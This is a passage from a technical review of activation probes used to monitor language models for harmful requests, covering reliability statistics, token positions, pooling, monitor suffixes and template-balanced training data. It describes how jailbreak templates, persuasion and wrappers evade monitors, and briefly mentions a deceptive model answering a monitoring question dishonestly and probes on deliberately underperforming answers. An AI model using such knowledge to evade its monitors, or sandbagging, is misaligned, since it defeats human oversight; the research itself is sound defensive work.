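The sizes in the table are calculated from Noël's coefficients. He reports a reliability of 0.021 for one framing pair and unlimited test prompts, so 1/(1 + F) is 0.021 and F is about 46. He also reports that F is 13.4 times I, which makes I about 3.4. The reliability of 0.018 that he gives for a single framing pair fits his other figures only if it assumes four blocks, which makes R about 32. These sizes give a reliability of 0.012 for one pair and one block, which matches a figure he reports separately.

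With four blocks of test prompts, the formula gives:

- for one framing pair, 1/(1 + 46 + 0.85 + 8), or about 0.02;
- for nine pairs, 1/(1 + 5.1 + 0.85 + 0.9), or about 0.13;
- for a very large number of pairs, 1/(1 + 0.85), or about 0.54.

More test prompts would barely help, because F is divided only by the number of framing pairs. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses a similar analysis, which divides the interaction variance by the sum of the interaction variance and the model's own variance. A ratio near one means that the measurement describes a pairing of model and instrument rather than the model alone. Noël's variances would give 46/47, or 0.98.

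Noël suggests that about nine framing pairs would bring the reliability to 0.80, assuming the models differ as much as their published scores do, with a spread of 0.102. But when he averaged over all 36 pairs, the spread was only 0.023. With the variances he measured, reaching 0.80 would take more than 180 pairs, even with unlimited test prompts. The models may be too similar on this measure to be worth ranking. The 36 pairs also aren't independent, since each framing appears in six of them, and he finds that ignoring this more than doubles the apparent reliability of the full design.

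Four models are too few to estimate these variances precisely. The model's share was 3.2% on Qwen3 and 13.1% on OLMo-2, and the reliability for one pair and one block was 0.067 and 0.263, respectively. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) ran a similar analysis on the safety scores of five models and found a coefficient of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The order of the terms is more trustworthy than their sizes. In all three of Noël's model families, the interaction between model and framing was larger than both the model's own variance and the interaction between model and items.

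### Pipeline choices and permuted labels

To reproduce the published scores, Noël had to settle details that the papers had left open, such as which layers to search for the maximum, whether to drop the start-of-text token and whitespace before averaging, whether to truncate long prompts, and which characters to use for line endings. He wrote 12 versions of the pipeline, all consistent with the published description, and added them as another facet. They accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source. Because he chose the 12 versions himself, a different set could give a different share. But the problem did arise in practice during the project, when a change of line endings reversed the sign of one of his own main results.

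A reproducible score may still have little to do with evaluation awareness. In the 400 test prompts, the "tests" are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "real use" examples are requests from users. A classifier that only counts words separates the two with an AUROC of 0.993, so a direction that picks up format would also score well. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) therefore tests each context in two formats. Taking the best score across 24 to 36 layers also raises the result for any direction.

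The right comparison is therefore the score of a direction that has been through the same procedure but carries no information about the concept. Manek's direction is an average of differences over 204 questions, each in two versions with the answer letter swapped:

d = (1/204) · Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations on the two versions of question i. For the control, Noël permuted the labels by flipping the sign of each difference at random:

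d* = (1/204) · Σ sᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ), with each sᵢ equal to +1 or −1

This control keeps the prompts, the averaging and the search over layers, but removes any consistent difference between the two versions. He repeated it 200 times and checked whether each published score was at least two standard deviations above the control's mean.

Manek's code contained two prompt layouts and no record of which one produced the published scores, so Noël tried both on four Qwen2.5 models. The control's mean ranged from 70% to 116% of the published score. No model passed with both layouts; one passed with the first and two others passed with the second. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score of 0.190 was below the control's mean with both layouts (0.220 and 0.203).

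A direction without content can score this well because the two kinds of test prompt differ along many directions at once. For a random direction, the expected squared separation, measured in standard deviations, is about

|δ|² / tr(Σ)

where δ is the difference between the class means and tr(Σ) is the total variance within a class. Noël's measurements put the resulting AUROC at about 0.57 for a single layer, and he observed 0.60. The search for the best layer then adds to this.

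A score that doesn't clear the control can't establish that the model is aware of being tested, but it isn't evidence that the model is unaware either. Not every published result failed. Noël could not run the permuted-label control for Chaudhary and colleagues' 15 models, but when he corrected for the search over layers, their correlation with model size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561.

### From comparing models to monitoring one

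Noël's study is a single-author preprint about comparing models, whereas the operator of a monitor usually wants to compare requests to one model. The 0.8% share and the reliability coefficients therefore don't apply directly to a monitor. The comparison of directions is more relevant because he made it within each model, but 0.37 is not an estimate of the effect of changing the chat template.

A session under live oversight is a different situation from a benchmark run, so the framings differ in meaning, whereas the Llama 3 and ChatML templates mark the same turns with different tokens. The framings also define the classes. Each direction is the difference between an evaluation framing and a deployment framing, so it includes everything that distinguishes the two passages. In a harmfulness direction extracted from matched pairs, by contrast, the template shift cancels.

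*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports an experiment closer to that case. True and false statements had the same instruction, so the shift caused by the instruction itself cancelled out. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the truth direction considerably, but different wordings of this instruction gave similar directions. This suggests that changing the model's task matters more than changing the wording, although the experiment did not vary the special tokens.

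Poulis and colleagues also found that the effect of sentence form depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on affirmative statements ranked negated ones almost perfectly in reverse at layers 4 to 10, but generalised well to them in the middle layers. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, their general truth direction g and interaction q accounted for similar shares of the variance, but q dominated in earlier layers and g in later ones. A comparison at a single layer can therefore greatly overstate or understate how much a direction depends on the prompt at other layers.

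An operator can use the same crossed design on a single model by scoring every request under every template, with the request as the object of measurement and the template as a facet. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) uses this design with patients in place of requests and the prompt template as one of several facets. Of its two coefficients, Eρ² counts only interactions with the patient as error, while Φ also counts effects that raise or lower every patient's score together.

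For a monitor, an interaction between request and template lowers both coefficients, while a uniform shift in scores between templates lowers only Φ. In the earlier invented example, every score was 2 lower under template B than under template A. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the variance between requests is 3.25 and the variance between the two templates is 2, so Eρ² is 1 and Φ is 3.25/5.25, or about 0.62. Neither coefficient uses the labels, so a monitor that reliably ranked requests by length could have a high Eρ². The operator still needs the AUROC within each template to check how well the monitor separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

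The lesson about pipelines applies here too, so an operator should store the exact prompt text and extraction code with the probe. The permuted-label control also applies, but it is less informative when the classes are easy to separate. Noël also ran it for refusal, using the harmful and harmless instructions of Arditi and colleagues. The AUROC was close to 1.0, which left little room for a real direction to beat the control. Across both concepts, the real direction beat the control by two standard deviations in only 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept.

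### Different directions with similar effects

Two directions with a low cosine can still have similar effects on a model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found much the same geometry as Noël among its 11 refusal directions. In Gemma 2 9B, directions from different samples of the same kind of refusal had cosines of 0.96 to 0.99, while directions for different kinds typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were close to perpendicular. Yet all 11 raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in nearly the same way when used for steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations as it writes.

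In the main comparison, the steering was so strong that the model refused almost everything, which would hide most differences between directions, so the results at lower strengths are more informative. At strength 30, a direction extracted from requests that treat the model as a person made it refuse 38% of harmless prompts, compared with 66% for a direction extracted from requests for help with crime. The first direction also reached 66% at strength 60. At these two points, the refusal rates on harmful prompts were nearly the same, at 100% and 98%. The two directions thus seem to produce the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, but at different strengths. However, the first makes the model stress that it is only an AI when it refuses, while the second makes it cite safety or ethics.

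Removing the directions gave less uniform results. Removing any one of them from Gemma's activations reversed between 0% and 14% of its refusals of harmful prompts. A direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal reversed 46% on average, over five random samples of prompts. The kinds evidently share a component, but a direction built from one kind can miss much of it.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar mismatch between geometry and effect while holding the model and training samples fixed. They extracted directions for 36 behaviours from Llama-2-7B-Chat using seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and the answer. Directions for the same behaviour from different prompt types had cosines of 0.07 to 0.86, while resampling the training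 data within one type gave cosines above 0.99. All seven types moved the model's answers in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly best. For some types, the researchers read the activations at a different token or gave the two classes opposite instructions, so format alone does not explain the wide range of cosines.

Similar averages can hide disagreement about individual cases. In that experiment, steering moved about a third of the test samples the wrong way. Braun (2026) reports in his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that the effects of different prompt types rose and fell together across datasets but agreed much less on individual samples. The weaker agreement on individual samples matters more for a monitor, because it has to judge one request at a time.

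Simple geometry can explain why many different directions work for steering. Suppose that in later layers, refusal depends on the dot product of the activations with a direction u. Adding α·r changes that dot product by α(r · u), so any r with a positive component along u will work if α is large enough. Shared components may not be the whole explanation, though. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared difference-of-means directions with ones trained by optimisation, and found similar effects on behaviour even though the two were almost exactly perpendicular. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that behaviour alone can't show that a particular direction represents a concept.

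A monitor takes the dot product of the activations with r, whereas steering adds r to them, so the parts of r that make no difference to steering still contribute to the monitor's score. Those parts may pick up a template shift or just add noise. If the activations of the two classes form equal, round clouds, a direction with a cosine of 0.37 to the best direction keeps 37% of the separation. The AUROC would then fall from 0.98 to about 0.78 if the classes were 3 standard deviations apart along the best direction, but would stay above 0.99 if they were 10 apart.

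## Choosing the token position at which to read

A probe needs a token position as well as a direction, and the position determines which template changes can affect the probe. Most monitors read in one of four places: the last token of the user's text, the last closing template token, a pool over many tokens, or a fixed suffix that the monitor adds.

| Where the probe reads | New system message or user header | Wrapper before the request | Wrapper after the request | New closing template tokens |
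|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the user's text | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed, and the token itself changes | Not exposed |
| Last closing template token | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed, and the token itself may change |
| Pool over the user's text | Exposed | Exposed, and the pool grows | Exposed, and the pool grows | Not exposed |
| Fixed suffix | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed only if the suffix comes after them |

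"Exposed" means only that the activations can change; the monitor may still work. A pool over the whole prompt, rather than just the user's text, is exposed to new closing tokens too.

Scores read at the last token of the user's text can depend on how the text happens to end, even though this looks like the safest single token to read. An activation depends heavily on its own token, and the last one is often a question mark, a full stop or whatever word the user finished on. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how much of the variation in scores along a harmfulness direction came from the token that ends the instruction. In 71 of 75 training runs, that token explained the scores. The scores still reflected something about the request, since among prompts with the same last token, the scores of models trained by the same recipe had a mean correlation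 of 0.74 in most of the recipes. Operators can check for this problem by adding or removing a final full stop and measuring how far the score moves.

The problem is worse when a wrapper continues after the request. If a jailbreak template ends with a list of rules, the last token of the user's text is the end of that list, which may be hundreds of tokens after the request. Attention can still carry information about the request to that token, but the probe reads at a position in text the attacker chose. The operator of a live monitor usually doesn't know where the request ends, unlike researchers who build the prompts themselves.

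### Harmfulness at one token, refusal at another

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the two single-token options in three chat models. They first deleted the closing template tokens from prompts containing harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, and found that the models refused less often.

| Model | Refused with closing tokens | Refused without them |
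|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

This fits Leong and colleagues' finding that refusal depends heavily on information gathered at the closing tokens. But the models still refused most of the requests, so refusal doesn't form only there. Deleting the tokens also produces a prompt unlike those in chat training, which could itself weaken refusal.

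Zhao and colleagues then turned to requests on which harmfulness and refusal come apart. At each layer and position, they averaged the activations on harmful requests that the model refused and on harmless requests that it answered. They compared the activation h on each remaining request with these two averages:

s = cos(h, mean of refused harmful) − cos(h, mean of answered harmless)

Activations at the last token of the user's text grouped by harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model had answered mostly scored above zero, and harmless requests that it had refused mostly scored below zero. The pattern reversed at the last closing token, where activations grouped by refusal, although in Llama 2 this happened only in later layers. The team also tried the tokens in between and two just before the end of the user's text. Both kinds of request grouped by harmfulness in all three models only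 at the last user token.

The requests came from different datasets, which complicates this result. For example, the harmless requests that models refused came from XSTest, as did some of the answered requests used to compute the harmless average, so similar wording could have put them in the same group. But wording can't easily explain why the same requests switched groups a few tokens later, so the contrast between positions is stronger evidence than the result at either one.

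Subtracting the means at the last user token gives what Zhao and colleagues call the harmfulness direction, and subtracting them at the last closing token gives a refusal direction. The two had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction to the activations on harmless requests could make a model refuse them. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction led the model to refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction led it to refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

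Both directions can cause refusal, so the researchers needed a task in which more harmfulness should lead to less refusal-like output. In their reply-inversion test, they followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Without steering, the model should answer "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction flipped many of these answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

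This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of the request. The test is less informative about the refusal direction because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. A direction that promotes such words would keep the answer at "No" even if the model's judgement had changed. Zhao and colleagues also added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every input token because it had little effect otherwise.

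Later work supports the separation more firmly than the causal claim. *HARC* (2026) reports similar structure in five model families, with the two directions furthest apart in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a cosine of 0.16 between the two directions in OpenAI's gpt-oss, a reasoning model. But part of the causal result did not reproduce when the paper compared steering along the harmfulness direction with steering along random directions of equal length. In that test, the harmfulness direction flipped none of the answers, so the causal claim rests on a Qwen model.

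### What a jailbreak changes

The choice of position affects how to interpret a low score on a jailbreak. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, built a harmfulness vector from harmful questions and harmless rewrites of them. In most of the four chat models they studied, successful jailbreaks made the activations noticeably less similar to this vector. They concluded that effective jailbreaks reduce the model's perception of harm.

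They read the activations at what they call the last instruction token, which in their work is the template tag that closes the instruction. Zhao and colleagues use a similar name for a different token, the last one in the user's own text. If the closing tag mainly encodes refusal, a lower score there may only mean that the model is about to comply, as it is in any successful jailbreak.

Ball and colleagues were aware of this possibility and repeated the analysis with a vector averaged over all token positions. The reductions were smaller in every model except MPT-7B. This doesn't settle the question, because models tend to refuse the harmful questions and answer the harmless ones, so the new vector could also contain refusal. The size of the reduction also didn't track the success of the attack. Casting the model as an evil confidant worked on 96.88% of requests in Qwen1.5-14B but produced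 a comparatively small reduction.

The two interpretations predict different results for a successful jailbreak. If the jailbreak keeps the model from detecting the harm, the separation between harmful and harmless requests should shrink at the request tokens. If it only suppresses refusal, the separation should survive there and shrink at the closing tokens. Testing this requires matched pairs, like those of Chowdhury and colleagues. Under role-play wrappers, most of the separation in their pairs survived at the request tokens but not at the closing tokens.

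The best token position to read seems to depend on the attack. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak templates and optimised suffixes generally pushed the refusal score below zero, while the harmfulness score often stayed high. Persuasion could also push the harmfulness score below zero, because it rewrites the request itself as a reasonable-sounding appeal, which leaves less for a harmfulness probe to detect.

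Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, devised a more general test of whether a score reflects the request or the model's decision. Take two models, A and B, and keep only the prompts that exactly one of them refuses. Let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's score predicts A's refusals on these prompts, and π_BA the AUROC with which B's score predicts B's refusals. Then compute

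Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

Π is positive if each score follows its own model's decision. It would be zero if both scores were the same judgement of the text, because that judgement would mispredict B's refusals to the same degree that it predicted A's. For comparison, the probability that a model opens its reply with a refusal phrase gave Π values of 0.45 and 0.49 on two sets of prompts.

Across 15 models, this test and two related ones supported Zhao and colleagues. Scores at the last user token were largely independent of the model's own decision, while scores at the last closing token varied with it. However, Π would also be zero if a score measured a judgement that all the models share about what to refuse, so passing the test doesn't prove that a score measures harm.

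### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness score into a monitor called Latent Guard. It averages the difference between the two cosines over all layers at the last user token and flags the prompt if the result is positive. It can be built from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples without gradient training. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate language model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each monitor classified correctly, with Latent Guard first.

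| Test prompts | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with an optimised suffix | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
| Harmful, rewritten as persuasion | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Harmful, in a jailbreak template | 100.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmless, but the model refused | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |
| Harmful, no jailbreak, but the model answered | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |

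Each column uses the prompts that its model handled wrongly, so Llama Guard's results differ between columns even though the classifier is the same. Latent Guard did better in most cases, but on Qwen2 it caught barely half of the requests in jailbreak templates. Every jailbreak prompt in the test was harmful, so the perfect scores on templates could partly come from Latent Guard reacting to the template itself. If so, it might also flag harmless role-play.

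Latent Guard also remained effective when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to answer such requests, but the harmfulness scores hardly changed. This gives Latent Guard a practical advantage over a monitor that reads refusal.

Detection was less reliable on new kinds of content. On passages from a moderation dataset published by OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught between 20% and 51% of harmful passages, depending on the category. Adding a small number of examples from the relevant category, such as 50, raised this to between 83% and 95%. These figures cover only harmful passages, so the gain may have come with more false alarms. The Llama 2 version did much better without extra examples, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to Llama 2's more uniform representation of harm. But that version also wrongly flagged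 about 65% of the safe messages in ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, so it may just flag more of everything.

The harmfulness direction varies with the kind of harm. In Qwen2, the direction for hateful and violent requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. A monitor that reads the last user token therefore needs examples from every category it should cover. A monitor that reads the closing tokens can generalise across categories, but it repeats the model's mistakes about what to refuse.

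Mishra and colleagues tested Latent Guard on harmful and harmless requests that had both been reworded, framed persuasively or put in jailbreak-style wrappers. Their baseline was a classifier using TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives rarer words more weight. With comparable training data, this baseline was better than the original Latent Guard at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones in all 15 models. Linear and non-linear probes reading the same token as Latent Guard also did better than it, but only about as well as classifiers that used general-purpose sentence embeddings and did not use the model's activations.

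The last closing token gave better detection. Mishra and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. At that threshold, their probes caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the model refused 32%. Some of the additional catches were hedged or unusually worded refusals that the researchers' phrase-matching had counted as answers. Others may be prompts that the model came close to refusing. A monitor of this kind can catch prompts that the model nearly refuses, but it is unlikely to catch a harmful request that the model shows no tendency to refuse.

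The choice of token therefore depends on the operator's goal. The last user token suits an operator who wants a check independent of the model's refusals, provided a plain text classifier can't do the same job, while the last closing token suits one who wants to improve the refusals the model already makes.

### Pooling over many tokens

A pooled probe combines several positions, so the operator doesn't have to find the end of the request. If xᵢ is the activation at token i of n, the three standard methods are:

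- mean pooling: s = (1/n) Σᵢ (w · xᵢ + b)
- maximum pooling: s = maxᵢ (w · xᵢ + b)
- attention pooling: s = Σᵢ aᵢ (w · xᵢ + b), where aᵢ = exp(q · xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · xⱼ)

In attention pooling, the probe learns a second vector, q, along with w, and uses q to weight each token. Google's probes for Gemini use variants of these methods.

A long wrapper dilutes the request under mean pooling. If 20 request tokens score 3 and 180 wrapper tokens score 0, the mean is only 0.3. Maximum pooling avoids this, but every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, a 10-token prompt would raise a false alarm 1% of the time and a 1,000-token prompt 63% of the time. Attention pooling can learn to give filler little weight, but because its weights sum to one, a longer wrapper can still dilute the request. A token with q · x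 = 5 receives 43% of the weight among 200 other tokens with q · x = 0, and 7% among 2,000. A new template can also shift the score by changing the weights.

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) shows why pooling across token positions might help and why the simplest version fails. Doda trained probes on the final prompt token of three chat models using ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on held-out harmful requests placed in jailbreak templates. Detection fell from 95.0% to 72.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 94.6% to 86.9% on Mistral-7B and from 95.0% to 63.6% on OLMo3-7B.

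Doda then applied the same probes to earlier tokens. In every missed jailbreak where he could locate the original request, the probe fired on the request's tokens. But taking the maximum score over all positions flagged 100% of the jailbreaks and 100% of the harmless prompts from XSTest, so a probe firing on a harmful request is little evidence that it detected the harm. The probes were trained only on final tokens, so their scores at other positions may not mean the same thing.

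Even a probe trained on individual tokens can be unreliable under maximum pooling, because it can learn to react to a few alarming words, and a single one can then determine the score. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives examples in which most of the probes it tested classified harmless discussion of game strategy as harmful.

Doda got better results from the sequence of activations than from any single peak. He reduced each activation to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, which describe sequences as movements between a few unobserved states, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless prompts. The score was the difference in how well the two models predicted the tokens of the user's text. This method caught 97.0% to 98.1% of the wrapped requests. It flagged 6.0% to 15.0% of the XSTest prompts, while the final-token probes flagged 23.0%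 to 36.0%. However, the evaluation had no harmless requests in the same jailbreak templates, so the method may partly detect the templates.

Results can also depend on whether one pools scores or activations. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, pooled raw activations from a version of GPT-4o before fitting a probe. Both the mean of the normalised activations and the maximum of each coordinate did worse than the last token alone. Maximum pooling helped only after a network called a sparse autoencoder had re-expressed each activation as a combination of a few features. Even then, probes trained on English text generalised poorly to other languages.

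A small experiment on deception probes, posted to an online forum in September 2026, suggests that the effect of a format change can depend on the pooling method. The author trained probes on role-play conversations and tested them on 912 honest or deliberately underperforming answers to multiple-choice questions, in Llama-3.2-3B. Replacing each answer with a fixed sentence that stated the same choice raised the AUROC from 0.221 to 0.428 when the probe averaged over the whole response, but lowered it from 0.577 to 0.385 when the probe averaged over only the last four tokens. The replacement also removed the model's reasoning, and each pooling method had its own probe, so format alone may not explain the difference. Still, someone who tested only one method would have been wrong to assume that the other responded the same way.

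### A suffix for the monitor alone

The monitor can add text to the prompt and read the activation there, instead of looking for the best existing token. In their version, called prompted probing, Tillman and Mossing place the conversation in a new prompt, follow it with a question such as whether the passage contains violence, and read the activation at the end. The question encourages the model to gather the relevant information at that point.

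Prompted probes did better than ordinary last-token probes on content moderation, factual errors and the sentiment of film reviews, especially with few training examples. Tillman and Mossing also trained probes on English and tested them on other languages, and trained probes on single messages and tested them on longer conversations. The prompted probes generalised at least as well as the unprompted ones in all four comparisons.

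Tillman and Mossing convert the conversation to plain text with the labels "User:" and "Assistant:", put all of it inside one user message, and then add the question. The monitor therefore always uses its own chat template, so a change in the template of the original conversation can affect the score only by changing what the model wrote. Wrappers still reach the monitor because they are part of the text. The method requires a second pass over the conversation, and Tillman and Mossing warn that a deceptive model might recognise the monitoring question and answer it dishonestly.

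*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) describes a monitor that avoids the second pass. A language model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for the tokens it has already processed. The monitor adds a 29-token suffix after the user's turn, reads the activation at the suffix's last token, and restores the stored state so that the suffix doesn't affect the reply. Unlike Tillman and Mossing's monitor, it keeps the original chat template, which can still influence the suffix through attention. David and Fomin both work for Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in monitoring that takes little compute.

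To find out which part of the suffix helps, David and Fomin wrote several kinds: an irrelevant fact, an instruction to read the message carefully, an instruction to make a decision, and several instructions to classify the message. The classification instructions were to sort the message by grammar or length, by whether its content was malicious or benign, or into A or B with neither label explained. They used 13 benchmarks, nine of which contained malicious prompts, and always tested the probe on a benchmark it was not trained on. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in points out of 100, compared with no suffix.

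| Suffix | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

The malicious-or-benign suffix improved the ranking in 22 of the 27 model-benchmark combinations. On Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels performed within two points of it, so the instruction to classify seems to matter more for ranking than the classes themselves. The gains on Qwen were small. Its AUROC was already about 0.94 without a suffix, and it was the only model running in thinking mode, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

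The wording of the classes did matter at a strict threshold. On Llama, the average detection rate at 1% false positives rose from about 31% to 51% with the malicious-or-benign suffix, but fell to about 22% with the A-or-B suffix. An operator who chose the suffix by AUROC alone could therefore lower the monitor's detection rate. On Gemma, even the instruction to read carefully raised detection by 17 percentage points, compared with 24 for the malicious-or-benign suffix.

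David and Fomin also tested how well a malicious direction transfers between sources, using the difference of means over all but one source of attacks to separate the remaining source from benign prompts. On Gemma, the AUROC rose from 0.74 to about 0.93 with any suffix, including the irrelevant fact. The average cosine between the directions for different sources was 0.18 without a suffix and 0.90 with a classification suffix. Much of this improvement evidently comes from reading at a fixed piece of text rather than from asking for a classification. On Llama and Qwen, the direction transferred well without a suffix, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.96.

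Pooling can provide much of the same benefit as adding a suffix. On Llama, the single-token probe had an average AUROC of 0.897 without a suffix and 0.936 with the malicious-or-benign suffix. At the same layer and without a suffix, the pooled probes reached 0.920 to 0.934. When pooling was combined with a suffix, the best attention-pooled probe reached 0.956.

The choice of layer complicates the comparison on Gemma. For a probe that pools the highest-scoring tokens, the malicious-or-benign suffix raised the AUROC from 0.908 to 0.954 at layer 47, but the same kind of probe reached 0.956 at layer 40 without a suffix. The single-token probe gained about three points at both layers, so a poor choice of layer doesn't explain the whole effect. Still, operators should try other layers before attributing an improvement to the suffix.

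David and Fomin measured transfer between datasets and used only one chat template per model, so their results don't show that a suffix makes a monitor template-invariant. Testing this would require running the same matched pairs with and without a new system message or wrapper, and checking whether the suffix reduces the shift in scores and preserves the gap between harmful and harmless requests.

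## Building training examples in which the template cannot predict the label

A probe learns whatever separates its training classes, whichever token it reads. If the harmful examples are jailbreak prompts and the harmless ones are ordinary chat messages, a probe can score almost perfectly by recognising the jailbreak format. It will then flag harmless role-play and may miss harmful requests that are worded plainly. Testing on more examples from the same two sources won't reveal the problem, because the format predicts the label there too.

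### How the template enters the direction

The sum used earlier to describe activations shows how this happens. Suppose a share p of the harmful training prompts and a share q of the harmless ones use template A, and the rest use template B. The difference of means is then

r = 2v + (p − q)(u_A − u_B) + (p + q)z_A + (2 − p − q)z_B

where v is the label shift that both templates share, u is each template's own shift and z its interaction. If all the harmful prompts use A and all the harmless ones use B, then p − q is 1 and r contains the whole shift between the templates. If p equals q, the shift cancels, even when most of the prompts use A.

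Even a modest imbalance in how often each class uses each template can badly distort a difference-of-means direction. In an invented example with no interaction between class and template, the two classes lie 3 standard deviations apart, and the two templates lie 10 apart in a perpendicular direction. If 60% of the harmful prompts and 40% of the harmless ones use template A, harmless requests in A score about 3 standard deviations higher than harmful requests in B along the difference of means. Logistic regression is much less affected, because it gives little weight to a direction along which each class is already widely spread. The template would shift its scores by only about 0.3 standard deviations in this example. But if the template predicts the label perfectly, logistic regression will also rely mainly on the template.

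Labels can also be predictable from features less visible than a chat template, such as position and length. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath studied probes for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text an AI agent will read, such as an email or web page. In the usual test data, injections arrive at predictable points in a conversation and add text to it. A logistic regression on seven numbers describing position and length, with no access to the model, reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98. Its AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 when they compared each attack with the same point in the same task without the injection.

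### Matched pairs in every template

The remedy is to build the training set from matched pairs:

1. For each harmful request, write a harmless twin on the same topic, in the same form and with as many of the same words as possible.
2. Put both requests into every chat template and wrapper, at the same position.
3. Give every cell, meaning each combination of label and template, the same number of prompts. If a prompt has to go, remove its twin as well.
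4. Compare the lengths of harmful and harmless prompts within each template, and rewrite or drop pairs until the distributions match.
5. Train a classifier that sees only the name of the template, and check that its AUROC is 0.5. Repeat the check with length alone.
6. Keep all versions of a pair together when splitting the data for training and testing.

The table shows one pair in four formats.

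| Format | Harmful request | Harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 template | How do I get into my flatmate's email? | How do I get into my old email? |
| ChatML template | How do I get into my flatmate's email? | How do I get into my old email? |
| Llama 3 template, role-play wrapper | You are a detective in a novel. A visitor asks: how do I get into my flatmate's email? | You are a detective in a novel. A visitor asks: how do I get into my old email? |
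| Llama 3 template, formatting wrapper | Answer in three bullet points: how do I get into my flatmate's email? | Answer in three bullet points: how do I get into my old email? |

Each format appears once with each label, so the format's name can't predict the label. In the earlier example with a 60–40 imbalance, the same check would give an AUROC of 0.60. The harmful request may still be a token or two longer, and only it contains the word "flatmate's". Neither difference matters in a single pair, but a probe could use either if it recurred throughout the dataset.

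Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, addressed the problem of recurring words in datasets of up to a million examples. They had Claude, Anthropic's language model, rewrite harmful requests from 31 public datasets and write a harmless twin for each. In one pair, the harmful request asks about printing passable banknotes at home and the harmless one asks about printing stage money. When a word kept appearing only in harmful requests or only in harmless ones, they had it included in the other kind in later pairs.

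For their jailbreak dataset, Wu and Wei put both requests of each pair into one wrapper, drawn from a set of 261, and ended both prompts with the same refusal. This stops the wrapper from predicting the label, and it takes fewer prompts than putting every pair into every wrapper. The larger design would, however, let researchers compare wrappers on identical requests.

Well-matched pairs are harder to classify, so a probe on a small model may need far more of them than the few hundred examples that often suffice. Wu and Wei trained an all-layer probe on true and false statements that differed only in the answer. It needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best performance on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, and about 240 on the 72-billion-parameter version. Copying pairs into more templates does not replace new requests, because 100 pairs in 20 templates make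 4,000 prompts but only 200 different requests.

The harmless counterparts also need checking, because a mislabelled one trains the probe on the wrong label in every template. Chowdhury and colleagues did not have theirs independently validated, and later found that one still contained a harmful request and another was malformed. Removing both pairs changed the reported effects by at most 0.81 percentage points, but this did not test the quality of the remaining counterparts.

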